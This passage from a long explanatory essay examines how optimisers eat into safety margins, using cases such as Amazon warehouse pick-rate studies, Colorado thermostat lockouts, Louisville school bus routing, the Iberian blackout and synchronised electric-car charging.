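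In the terms used for power grids, injuries had moved from the objective to a constraint. This approach can protect people well if the threshold is strict enough, but the team held pickers' injuries at their existing level and looked for how much faster they could work. Its solution raised the rate from 282 items an hour to 341, more than one and a half times Elderwand's later limit. To keep injuries from rising, Amazon would also have had to increase unpaid time off by more than 600 percent and staff every position. The solution also called for many more write-ups, even though the same report linked write-ups to injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the solution.

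Amazon followed one recommendation for a while. In October 2020 it reduced the share of workers its system flagged for discipline in certain jobs from the slowest 5 percent to the slowest 3 percent, but it has since gone back to 5. In 2021, a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse halved musculoskeletal injuries among pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on other tasks. Their pick rate fell from 300 an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The committee saw no evidence that the programme became permanent.

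### The counter-study and the Washington ruling

In July 2022 the Soteria team proposed a trial in which pods would arrive at least 10 or 15 seconds apart. Amazon's safety department asked Core AI to analyse the same data independently. Core AI is a team of economists, engineers and scientists, not an AI system. Austin Nichols, one of the two analysts, described the work in testimony that appears in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*.

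Nichols and a colleague had daily records for picking and stowing at 58 sites from May 2020 to March 2022. They compared individual workers rather than whole sites, because a busy day or an unusual mix of staff can change both pace and injuries across a building. They counted only injuries that needed more than first aid. In the raw data, faster work went with fewer injuries, but their preferred estimate showed no statistically significant relationship. Longer gaps between pods went with fewer injuries among pickers but more among stowers. They advised against the trial because it might raise injury rates, and Amazon dropped it.

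This analysis weakens Soteria's case but does not show that a fast pace is safe. Nichols himself said that the link between speed and fewer injuries was probably not causal, since skilled people tend to be both quicker and less prone to injury. Core AI also had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast their managers expected them to work, and it could not track individuals from one day to the next. A picker who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and reported the injury later would appear in the data as a slow worker who got hurt.

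Soteria also had serious problems. Within a few weeks in 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring rates, paused discipline and allowed unlimited unpaid leave, so the effects of each change are hard to separate. The leave may have reduced reported injuries by letting people stay home when they felt sore. Neither side had experimental data, so the obvious next step was a carefully monitored trial, which on Nichols's own reading of the evidence should have started with pickers alone.

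Amazon calls Soteria flawed, says it never used it, and points out that a judge ruled in its favour after hearing the evidence. Washington's safety regulator, the Department of Labor & Industries, had alleged in *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2021) that Amazon's systems for monitoring and disciplining workers were directly connected to musculoskeletal injuries. It judged 10 of 12 work processes at a second site a serious hazard, according to its *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four of the state's citations in July 2024, finding that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the state had not persuasively linked high injury rates to specific jobs. The appeals board declined to review the decision that October, and the regulator planned to go to superior court, as the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another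 victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports. Amazon says the federal regulator, OSHA, later withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations in a settlement.

The ruling is a defeat for the claim that regulators had proved the pace hazardous, but it carries less weight as a judgment on the statistics. Pfeifer told the lawyers that he wouldn't be able to understand anything after the second page of Core AI's paper, and he saw little use in having Nichols explain it.

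The committee's evidence has gaps as well. Amazon gave it only 285 documents, nearly half of them first-aid training material, and none of the data behind the studies. The report is openly hostile to Amazon, but it quotes at length from the company's own papers, and those quotations do not depend on Sanders's opinion.

Amazon also argues that deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28 percent. But the company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so the trend is little evidence of what happens when a picker speeds up. Amazon further argues that it expects only what most of the team at a site already achieves. Such a target is achievable, but people can do a job for months before it injures them. Workers who leave with bad backs are also no longer counted, so the standard is based on those who remain.

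### What robots did to injuries

Better evidence on pace comes from outside Amazon. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compares injuries at robotic and conventional Amazon fulfilment centres, using annual records from more than 140 sites in the late 2010s. Robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries (those that kept people off work) and 77 percent more non-severe ones. The non-severe injuries were largely sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries, after which people often move to lighter duties.

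Robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting, and the people who remain do fewer kinds of task at a faster pace. To test whether pace mattered, the researchers looked at busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. Sprains and strains rose at robotic sites, relative both to other injuries and to conventional sites. More diligent recording of minor injuries at robotic sites would not obviously explain why this pattern sharpened during a sale. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that workers at robotic sites, in online posts, called the job less exhausting but described targets two or three times as high. Nobody verified those posts, and the study measures the whole change to robotic work, not any particular algorithm.

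Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the initial ratio of non-severe to severe ones. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 4 severe and 3 non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year. Applying the study's percentages gives 2.4 severe and 5.3 non-severe, so the total rises from 7 to 7.7, although a manager who tracks only lost workdays would see a 40 percent improvement. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries start out at more than about half the number of severe ones.

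Amazon's own figures follow a similar pattern. In its US warehousing business, injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 79 percent in the six years to 2025, while all recordable injuries fell by 39 percent. The difference could mean that injuries have become milder, or that more hurt workers now get light duties instead of days off. However, a coalition of unions found that the rate of serious injuries at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024 was nearly double the rate elsewhere in the industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

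A survey of 1,484 Amazon workers also linked injuries to difficulty keeping up. The researchers recruited respondents through social media advertisements and had some funding from a pro-labour group, and Amazon objected to both (Los Angeles Times, *Pain, exhaustion rampant among Amazon warehouse workers, study says*, 2023). People in pain may be more likely to answer such an advertisement, so the survey is weak evidence of how common injuries are.

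### How an average hides a breach

Suppose a warehouse adopts Elderwand's limit but applies it to the average. Of ten pickers, eight make 1,700 picks a shift and two make 2,700. The average is 1,900, so the warehouse complies even though two people exceed the limit by 39 percent. The same can happen with one person's weekly average, since four shifts of 1,700 picks and one of 2,700 also average 1,900.

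An average lets one person's spare capacity offset another's excess, but this doesn't reduce the strain on the second person's body. An optimiser also makes this worse than chance would, because if the two fastest pickers are the cheapest source of an extra item, it gives them more work until the average reaches the limit. The constraint has to apply to each person and each shift, and probably to shorter periods as well.

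Annual injury figures hide peaks for the same reason. A Senate review found 45 injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day 2019, including minor ones, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024). Amazon disputed the finding. Safety statistics normally give such rates as if the period had lasted a year, so the figure presumably doesn't mean that nearly half the staff got hurt during the sale.

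### What quota laws require

Several US states now regulate warehouse quotas. Washington's law requires quotas to leave time for rest and meal breaks, using the toilet, and fetching tools and safety equipment. California, New York and Minnesota have also passed warehouse protection laws, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*. New York requires employers to give workers their quotas in writing, and a newer law there requires a programme to reduce ergonomic injuries.

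These rules limit the time a quota can take up, but they don't set a maximum number of movements. In a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks and another 20 minutes for toilets and equipment, a picker working at 350 items an hour still makes about 3,030 picks, more than 50 percent above Elderwand's limit. New York's injury-reduction law could in principle fill that gap, since it deals with the physical risk directly.

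Enforcement also depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million under the state's quota law over two facilities. In November 2026 New York's labour department began investigating JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island. Irizarry Aponte, in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, quotes a worker whose supervisors asked for 150 units an hour while managers privately called 250 the "new normal". Amazon replied that it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. A rule that flags the slowest 5 percent has no fixed number, but workers can avoid being flagged only by working faster than others.

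### Locked thermostats in Colorado

Heat is a more urgent limit, because it can kill within hours. On August 30, 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their thermostats. The households had joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could raise their temperature settings when demand for electricity was high. Customers could normally override the change, but this time their thermostats displayed an energy emergency message and they could not lower the temperature. Outdoor temperatures were above 90°F (32°C), and some people reported 88°F (31°C) indoors.

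Xcel told the Denver television station KMGH that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It said this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override its control. Xcel was using conventional remote control to respond to a shortage, and its explanation did not involve AI. The utility also had a reasonable case for acting, because a grid that runs short may need load shedding, which deliberately cuts off some customers' electricity and so turns off their air conditioners altogether.

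The customers had consented, but mostly to an arrangement they could leave on any given afternoon. The override did more than keep them happy. Xcel couldn't know who was pregnant, ill or looking after a baby, and the override let each household enforce its own limit without having to explain it. Once Xcel removed it, the same command went to homes that heat up at very different speeds. With the air conditioning off, indoor temperature after t hours is roughly

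T(t) = T_out − (T_out − T_start) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ measures how slowly the building warms. Suppose it is 95°F outside and 76°F indoors. After four hours, a well-insulated house with a τ of 20 hours reaches 79°F, while a top-floor flat with a τ of 5 hours reaches 86°F. If nine homes in ten are like the house, the average is 80°F, and a report to the control room would look reassuring.

The people most at risk are older people, infants, and those with heart disease or other chronic illnesses. Coroners in British Columbia counted 619 heat-related deaths after the province's 2021 heatwave. Ninety-eight percent of the victims were exposed to the fatal heat indoors, and two thirds were 70 or older. Thermostat control played no part in those deaths, but they show how dangerous an overheated home can be. Older people often sense heat poorly, so they may not use the override in time. A sensible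 design would keep the override and also release any home that passes a set indoor temperature, which thermostats already measure.

### Waiting to cross

At a pedestrian crossing, the limit is how long people will wait. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on traffic engineering, warns that pedestrians become impatient after about 30 seconds and grow more likely to cross against the signal. Its 2000 edition rates that likelihood as low for delays under 10 seconds and very high for delays over 60. These ratings are broad categories rather than a measured curve, and the likelihood also depends on whether traffic leaves a gap to cross.

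Many signal optimisers account for pedestrians only through a minimum crossing time. Others include pedestrian delay as a weighted term in the objective. In 2014, Transport for London began trials of a version of SCOOT that uses cameras to count the people waiting to cross and lengthens their green signal when there is a crowd. This helps people get across but does not necessarily shorten their wait.

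The weight matters a great deal. Suppose a crossing on a fixed timetable stops traffic for 20 seconds once every C seconds, and people can start to cross only in the first g = 7 seconds. If they arrive evenly, their average wait is

(C − g)² / (2C)

On a road carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, like the main road in the earlier junction example, each stop delays drivers by a total of 100 vehicle-seconds. If pedestrians' time is given a weight of zero, the best plan is never to stop the traffic. If 60 people an hour cross and a second of their time counts as much as a second of a vehicle's, the best cycle is about 110 seconds and pedestrians wait an average of 48 seconds.

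Equal weight does little for people at quiet crossings. If only 6 people an hour cross, the best cycle lengthens to nearly six minutes and their average wait to 2 minutes 46 seconds. Few of them will wait that long, and the system may not register those who run across on red as a problem, because its detectors count cars.

A constraint works better here than a penalty. Capping the longest pedestrian wait at 60 seconds means a 67-second cycle. Compared with the equal-weight plan, this adds less than 2 seconds to the average driver's delay at the busier crossing and less than 4 at the quiet one. The average pedestrian then waits 27 seconds, just within the manual's 30-second threshold, although 45 percent still wait more than 30 seconds.

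## Efficiency gained by using up safety margins

Optimisers tend to remove spare capacity because their objectives seldom reward it. An idle loading bay, a bus scheduled to wait ten minutes and a power station held at half output all cost money every day, and they earn it back only when something goes wrong. Removing them saves money immediately, but the resulting harm tends to come later and suddenly.

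### Why the last few percent cost so much

Suppose trucks arrive at random at a warehouse with one loading bay, and unloading takes 20 minutes on average but varies a lot. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait is

waiting time = service time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the bay's capacity in use. At 80 percent, trucks wait 4 service times, or 80 minutes. At 95 percent they wait 19 service times, or more than six hours. The bay handles only 19 percent more trucks, but each one waits nearly five times as long.

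The first increases in utilisation add little waiting time, which makes the effect of later ones surprising. Raising utilisation from 50 to 60 percent adds 10 minutes to the average wait, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds 200 minutes.

The delay also takes time to build up. At utilisation u, a queue that starts empty takes very roughly 1/(1 − √u)² service times to settle at its average length. That is about 90 service times at 80 percent utilisation and 1,560 at 95 percent. For a bay that works around the clock and takes 20 minutes per service, this means about 30 hours and three weeks respectively. A one-week trial at 95 percent would therefore make the new schedule look better than it is.

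A plan based on averages does not account for queues. If a truck arrives exactly every 21 minutes and takes exactly 20 to unload, no queue forms and the spare minute looks like waste. In practice, queues form because trucks arrive in bunches and some take longer to unload than others. Appointments reduce the bunching and shorten the wait, but the wait still rises steeply near full capacity unless all the variation is removed.

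### School buses in Jefferson County

On August 9, 2023, the first day of school in Louisville, Kentucky, some pupils did not get home until nearly 10 p.m., the local television station WDRB reported. Their district, Jefferson County Public Schools, had just switched to bus routes that the company AlphaRoute had designed with its optimisation software. The fullest account is *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit that the district commissioned from Prismatic Services.

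The district was short of drivers. It had ended the previous year with 731 routes and expected to start the new one with about 550 drivers. By internal estimates, a new plan that gave families more choice of school would add 100 to 125 routes. AlphaRoute's plan needed only 567 buses. It relied on three main school start times an hour apart, so that most buses could make three runs in a row instead of the two that drivers were used to.

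AlphaRoute asked the district for its planning assumptions in a spreadsheet and later added its own notes, several of which cut the time allowed.

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per pupil | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

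The district had put question marks after the first three answers, so they were probably guesses. On a run with 12 stops and 40 pupils, stopping and boarding take 18 minutes 40 seconds by the district's figures and half that by AlphaRoute's. If the district was right, the bus falls another 9 minutes 20 seconds behind on every run. With five minutes to spare before each bell and no other slack, it reaches the first school about 4 minutes late, the second 14 minutes late and the third 23 minutes late.

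GPS records from August 9 show a similar pattern. Among buses with a recorded arrival, 45 percent were late for schools starting at 7:40, 74 percent for those starting at 8:40 and more than 80 percent for those starting at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57 percent arrived after dismissal, and 16 percent arrived more than 45 minutes after it. The auditors caution that some buses may have been wrongly recorded as late, because the district had not properly set up the GPS boundaries around its schools. Unfamiliar routes must also have slowed the drivers.

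Managers made the decisions that left the plan so little room for error. They dropped a phased start and introduced the school choice plan, the new start times and the new routes on the same day. They kept the transport department out of most of the planning, although its director had asked to take part. The agreement with AlphaRoute set no delivery date for the routes. The district expected most of them in March, but according to the audit the final version came on July 17, about three weeks before school began. AlphaRoute disputes that date and several other findings (Louisville Public Media, 2024), and it later sent the school board a 16-page reply.

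The plan also overlooked two schools and provided no stops for about 1,500 pupils who had permission to stay at their old schools. Staff added stops by hand, and the total rose from 33,363 to 38,389. AlphaRoute blamed the lateness on these additions, because travel times on some routes had not been updated to match. The auditors replied that many of the new stops repaired AlphaRoute's own omissions. Their estimates for such repairs add up to 5,018 stops, which would account for nearly the whole increase, but neither side could document why each stop was there. Whoever was responsible, the plan could not absorb the extra stops. They amount to four or five per bus each morning, which at a minute each would use up most of a five-minute margin.

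Several days before school began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. One principal's team warned that buses would not reach their school until more than an hour after dismissal. The central office's answer was essentially "let's see what happens on the first day of school."

The plan's slack was in seats rather than minutes. The district planned for all of its roughly 62,700 eligible pupils, but drivers counted only about 51,100 on the morning buses that December, though some families may have given up on the buses by then. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has slightly more eligible pupils and also uses three start times. It checked how many pupils actually rode, assigned more pupils to each bus than there were seats, and needed 519 buses, compared with Jefferson's 550 or so. The auditors note that the two districts are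 not completely comparable.

AlphaRoute told the school board that the new start times came from its algorithms and mathematical modelling. The audit attributes the problems to flawed routes, poor project management and ignored warnings, not to AI. WDRB reported that the superintendent accepted the audit's findings on transport.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

An operator can also run out of capacity to repair its schedule. When a winter storm hit the United States just before Christmas 2022, most airlines recovered within days, but Southwest did not. Each cancelled flight left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city, and the airline's crew-scheduling software had to find replacements. By Southwest's account, the software worked as designed but could not keep up with the number of changes, so staff had to match crews to flights by hand.

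In the queue formula, u had passed 1. Above that point the average wait is undefined, because the backlog keeps growing until less work arrives. Southwest caught up only by flying about a third of its schedule for several days. The US Department of Transportation counted 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers, and announced a $140 million penalty a year later. The software was conventional, and the pilots' union blamed years of neglected investment in technology.

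### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off all electricity in mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting around 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel found many interacting causes and no single root cause. It did not blame an AI system or an optimiser.

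The causes involve *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work and is measured in megavars (Mvar). Lightly loaded lines produce it, and too much of it raises the voltage. Generators can absorb the excess to hold the voltage down, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switch on and off.

Spain had little margin in its voltage limits. The harmonised European range for a 400 kV grid ends at 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which generators could legally disconnect was therefore at most 5 kV, and zero for some generators. With a limit of 420 kV, it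 would have been 15 or 20 kV.

Most renewable plants made voltage swings worse because they ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar farm that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar will absorb only 10 Mvar if it cuts its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Some plants had no limit on how fast they could change output, so a change in their set-points (target outputs) could make the voltage jump about as sharply as if an operator had switched a piece of equipment.

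Market schedules drove some of these changes. Spain had moved from hourly to quarter-hourly trading, which allows 96 schedule changes a day instead of 24. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) argues that hourly trading would have given operators more time to restore their margins. That is possible, but hourly schedules can also change in larger steps.

Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but the rule counted them as compliant if they met their target in at least 75 percent of each hour's samples. A station could therefore miss the target for 15 minutes in every hour and still pass, although the final collapse took only about 90 seconds. Applying a limit on picks to a worker's weekly average has the same flaw. Some stations fell short even of the 75 percent. The rule also set no required speed of response, and Morão notes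 that the body responsible for designing the penalties had never designed them.

Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some shortly before, while the voltage was low during two bouts of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. To calm the oscillations, they also cut exports and reconnected lines. This worked, but the lines then carried less power, which raised the voltage. By 12:32 the voltage was back below 420 kV and the grid looked stable, with about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity connected.

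| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise. Over the next minute large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces. |
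| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Frequency drops and load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last connection, trips. |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete. |

Each disconnection removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. The plants near Granada alone had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

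Morão's figures suggest that the grid had not reached the limit of what it could absorb, although the paper describes it that way. At 12:33:00, conventional stations in southern Spain had about 1,000 Mvar of unused capacity, and another 2,700 Mvar of reactors were disconnected. Too little of this capacity could be used within a minute.

Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that operators had also checked the grid against the N-1 rule that morning and that it passed. But many renewable plants shared private connections to the grid, so one overvoltage could disconnect several at once. At least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

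### Was the Spanish margin sacrificed to save money?

Morão makes the best case that it was. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decides each day how many conventional plants must run to control voltage. On 28 April only 11 thermal plants were running for this purpose, the fewest so far that year. Another had been declared unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica chose not to replace it.

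Each megawatt-hour from such a station displaces one from wind or solar. The mechanism that pays for this and for other grid constraints cost €240 million in 2019 and €1.2 billion in 2024, and critics accused the operator of being too cautious. The operator's financial incentive depended on how much energy it scheduled for voltage control, not on reliability, so it left out the benefit of the safety margin.

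This is plausible, but the motive is inferred from an incentive. The operator's stated reason was that voltages looked adequate at the time, and the panel had no mandate to assign responsibility. Several of the weaknesses were ordinary neglect, such as missing penalties and badly set protection equipment, so the failure wasn't a case of one calculation going too far. The trade outlet Enlit reports that gaps between expected and actual reactive power had occurred in Spain before.

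The type of margin matters as well. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reactive-power margin could have prevented the cascade. Some commentators blamed a lack of *inertia*, the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK research centre UKERC, points out that the panel found even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe.

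Some of that margin would have been fairly cheap to provide. Morão puts Spain's unused renewable capacity for voltage control at 24 GW. Portugal already sent voltage or reactive-power targets directly to its larger renewable plants, while Spain emailed instructions and allowed several days to carry them out. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) announced that it had begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage dynamically. It had received 125 applications from wind, solar and similar plants, and 24 were ready for testing.

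### Two models of systems driven to their limits

Two theories suggest that thin safety margins result from more than bad decisions. In the first, growth and repair together push the grid towards its limit, although nobody intends this. In the second, good design itself makes the system vulnerable.

*Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a model that simulates a power grid day by day over many years. Demand grows slightly each day, by about 1.8 percent a year. Lines fail at random, and a solver then finds the cheapest way to meet demand, cutting supply only as a last resort. Overloaded lines may then trip too, and the solver reruns after each new failure until the cascade stops. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were overloaded.

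When margins are wide, blackouts are rare and engineers upgrade little, so demand growth narrows the margins until frequent blackouts prompt upgrades. The simulated grid settles between these extremes, close to the loading at which large cascades become likely. If this is right, an optimiser that sends more power through the same lines may only postpone the next upgrade, because demand growth uses up the added capacity. In some of the simulations, measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent.

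The model predicts that blackout sizes follow a *power law*, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) found a pattern of this kind in 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, also found strong support for a power law. They found no fall in the frequency of large blackouts between 1984 and 2006, which is what one would expect if growth kept using up improvements.

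The statistical evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found that a power law fits the sizes of US blackouts, but that several other curves fit about as well. Storms cause many large blackouts and may shape the distribution themselves. Real planners also strengthen grids before anything fails. Spain's grid collapsed in spring with lightly loaded lines, while the model's cascades come from overloaded ones, so the model's mechanism doesn't apply to Spain, though its general idea of eroding margins may still apply.

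Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed the second theory, *highly optimized tolerance*, in a 1999 paper of that name. A designer has limited resources for protection and puts them where they reduce expected losses most. The resulting system copes very well with the hazards the designer planned for, but badly with rare or unexpected ones.

Suppose a grid company has 11 units of protection to divide between two hazards, and that a hazard with r units of protection causes a loss of 100/r when it strikes. The first hazard has a 10 percent chance of striking each year and the second a 0.1 percent chance. The split that minimises expected loss gives 10 units to the first and 1 to the second. Its expected loss is 1.1 a year, compared with 1.8 for an equal split. But when the rare hazard strikes, the optimised grid loses 100, while a grid with an equal split would lose only 18. If the company has misjudged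 the second hazard and it is as common as the first, the optimised grid loses an average of 11 a year, compared with 3.6 for an equal split.

The same reasoning also produces a power law when there are many hazards, so the sizes of past blackouts can hardly show which theory is right. Stubna and Fowler (2003) fitted Carlson and Doyle's model to North American blackouts and got a better match after allowing for some misallocated protection, which suggests that real grids are not perfectly optimised. The Iberian blackout gives the theory partial support. Spain's emergency defences were designed for falling frequency and failed against rising voltage. But an optimal designer would not have left reactors to be switched manually or a penalty scheme unwritten. Spain had also recorded voltage instability on four days earlier that year, two of them in the week before the blackout.

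The theories lead to different advice. If growth keeps using up margins, the margin added by a one-off investment will not last, so somebody has to set a minimum and defend it as demand rises. If the problem is that systems are optimised against a fixed list of hazards, the remedy is to accept slightly worse normal performance in return for some protection against unlisted hazards.

### Can better forecasts replace a margin?

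Engineers who want thinner margins reasonably argue that margins partly make up for what operators don't know, so operators who know more can safely keep less. Many grid companies used to rate their power lines as if every summer day were hot. In 2021 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered them to adjust the ratings to the air temperature, which lets the lines carry more power on cool days without coming any closer to overheating.

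The same applies to reserves. Suppose a grid's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A reserve of 3,090 MW will then cover all but one hour in a thousand. If a better forecast halves the errors, 1,545 MW gives the same protection, so the saving does not use up any safety margin.

However, the forecast has to improve in bad hours as well as ordinary ones. Suppose one hour in a hundred is stormy, and forecast errors in those hours have a standard deviation of 2,000 MW that the new forecast does not reduce. Across all hours, the old reserve falls short in about 1.6 hours per thousand and the new one in about 3.2. The risk doubles even though the forecast is better 99 percent of the time. If the forecast can identify stormy hours in advance, the operator can keep a larger reserve only for those hours and save money the rest of the time.

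The margin must also exist only to cover forecast errors, because a better demand forecast does not prevent a transformer from tripping or correct a relay's wrong setting. The remaining capacity has to respond in time, which much of Spain's did not. The operator also has to hold the risk constant instead of using the improvement to take on more load, which is difficult if Dobson and Carreras are right about growth.

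Even when all of these conditions hold, a thinner margin leaves less room for a surge. Suppose appointments at the loading bay halve the irregularity of the traffic, which roughly halves the wait at any given load. The bay can then run at 89 percent of capacity with the same 80-minute average wait that it had at 80 percent. If truck arrivals increase by 10 percent and stay at that level, the average wait eventually rises to more than seven hours, compared with about two and a half hours if the bay had still been running at 80 percent without appointments.

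## Many optimisers responding to the same signal

When many optimisers receive the same signal and make the same choice at the same moment, they can cause a surge even without a storm or an unusually busy day. Each one may be working properly and saving its owner money.

### Cars that start charging together

Suppose 100,000 households plug in electric cars in the evening. Each charger draws 7 kW, and its software minimises the owner's bill. If a cheap tariff starts at 23:30 and every car begins charging then, demand rises by 700 MW at once, roughly the output of a large generating unit.

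The owners gain nothing from starting together. A car that needs three hours of charge costs the same to charge from 23:30 as from 02:00, because either way it finishes before the cheap period ends at 05:30. The start time therefore depends on how the software breaks ties, and the obvious rule is to start as soon as the price drops. Spreading the starts would not raise the owners' bills, but nothing in the software's objective rewards it.

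Many European power stations already change their output at the same time, at the start of a trading hour, because that is when their contracts change. Demand changes gradually, so the mismatch makes the grid's frequency rise or fall sharply around the hour. On the evening of 10 January 2019, one such dip coincided with a faulty measurement on the lines between Germany and Austria. Frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz to about 49.8 Hz, and the French grid operator cut off industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance.

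Consumer devices could soon cause swings in electricity demand large enough to matter nationally. In *Operational Metering Requirements*, a study for Great Britain's system operator, Akoury, Weston and colleagues (2025) calculate that swings of 420 MW, equivalent to 60,000 cars charging at 7 kW each, would exceed the risk the operator accepts. They expect swings of this size by 2028 at the latest. The figure comes from modelling slow meters, which give the control room readings up to 30 seconds old, so it is not a general limit on how fast demand can change.

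### Great Britain's randomised delay

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* address the problem by requiring home and workplace charge points to add, by default, a random delay of up to 600 seconds whenever they are about to start charging or change their charging rate. Charge points must be capable of delays up to 1,800 seconds, and a remote command can change the maximum. The owner can cancel the delay. The delay also does not apply if another system has already added an equivalent one, or if the charger is providing a response service to the grid, which a delay would undermine.

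If the delays are evenly spread, demand rises by 70 MW per minute, or about 23 MW per minute at the longest setting. Other power stations and batteries can match that far more easily than a single jump of 700 MW. But after ten minutes all 100,000 cars are charging, and the load is the same 700 MW as without the delay. The rule limits how fast demand rises, which matters for the national grid's frequency, but it does almost nothing for a street transformer that cannot supply all the cars on its street at once.

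The evidence that the problem exists is fairly good. BEIS's impact assessment, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), cites a home-charging trial called Electric Nation. Among drivers who had chosen to delay charging, demand surged at 22:00 to more than the normal end-of-rush-hour peak. It stayed within the substation's limits, probably because homes were using little other electricity. The government chose ten minutes as the default because some respondents to its consultation worried about inconvenience to drivers.

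There is less evidence that the delay works. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) examined how the rules were introduced, and described the use of functions such as the delay as "immature". Consumers tended to ignore the smart functions rather than override them. That is disappointing for most of the functions, but the delay operates by default, so it applies even to owners who have never heard of it.

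Manufacturers reported the delay function for only 54 percent of the charge points launched in the second half of 2022, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Electric vehicle smart charging process evaluation*. Some may have had the function but not advertised it, because few buyers want it. The department planned an interim evaluation of the regulations' impact by 2025, but published measurements of how much the delay has flattened real surges are hard to find, so the case for it still rests mostly on calculations.

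The local peak is the harder problem. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, 2025) recorded charging at 96 homes where software scheduled it for when electricity was cheap, typically 23:30 to 05:30. They then used the data to simulate networks of 120 and 205 households. Once more than about 20 percent of homes had electric cars, a new peak formed near 01:00. Beyond 30 percent, it was consistently higher than the ordinary evening peak, and at its worst it was 2.4 to 4 times as high, depending on the network.

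The charging took place in real homes scattered across the country, but the transformers were overloaded only in a simulation that put those homes on the same street. The 30 percent threshold was the same in all twelve configurations, which the researchers take as a sign that it may be general. That seems a little generous, because changing the transformer or moving the cars along the street hardly alters how much electricity people use at 01:00, so most of the twelve runs could be expected to give the same threshold.

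The study did not test the randomised delay, but shifting start times by up to ten minutes would probably not remove a peak made of charging sessions that last for hours. Samende and colleagues propose paying companies that schedule charging if they spread it out. The local network operator would give each company a capacity allowance that changes with network conditions, pay it for staying within the allowance and add a reward for smoother demand. The scheduler's objective would then, in effect, include the load on the transformer.

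### Feedback between price and demand

In the charging example, the tariff stays fixed whatever the cars do. If the price instead changes with demand, the cars' response to one price helps set the next.

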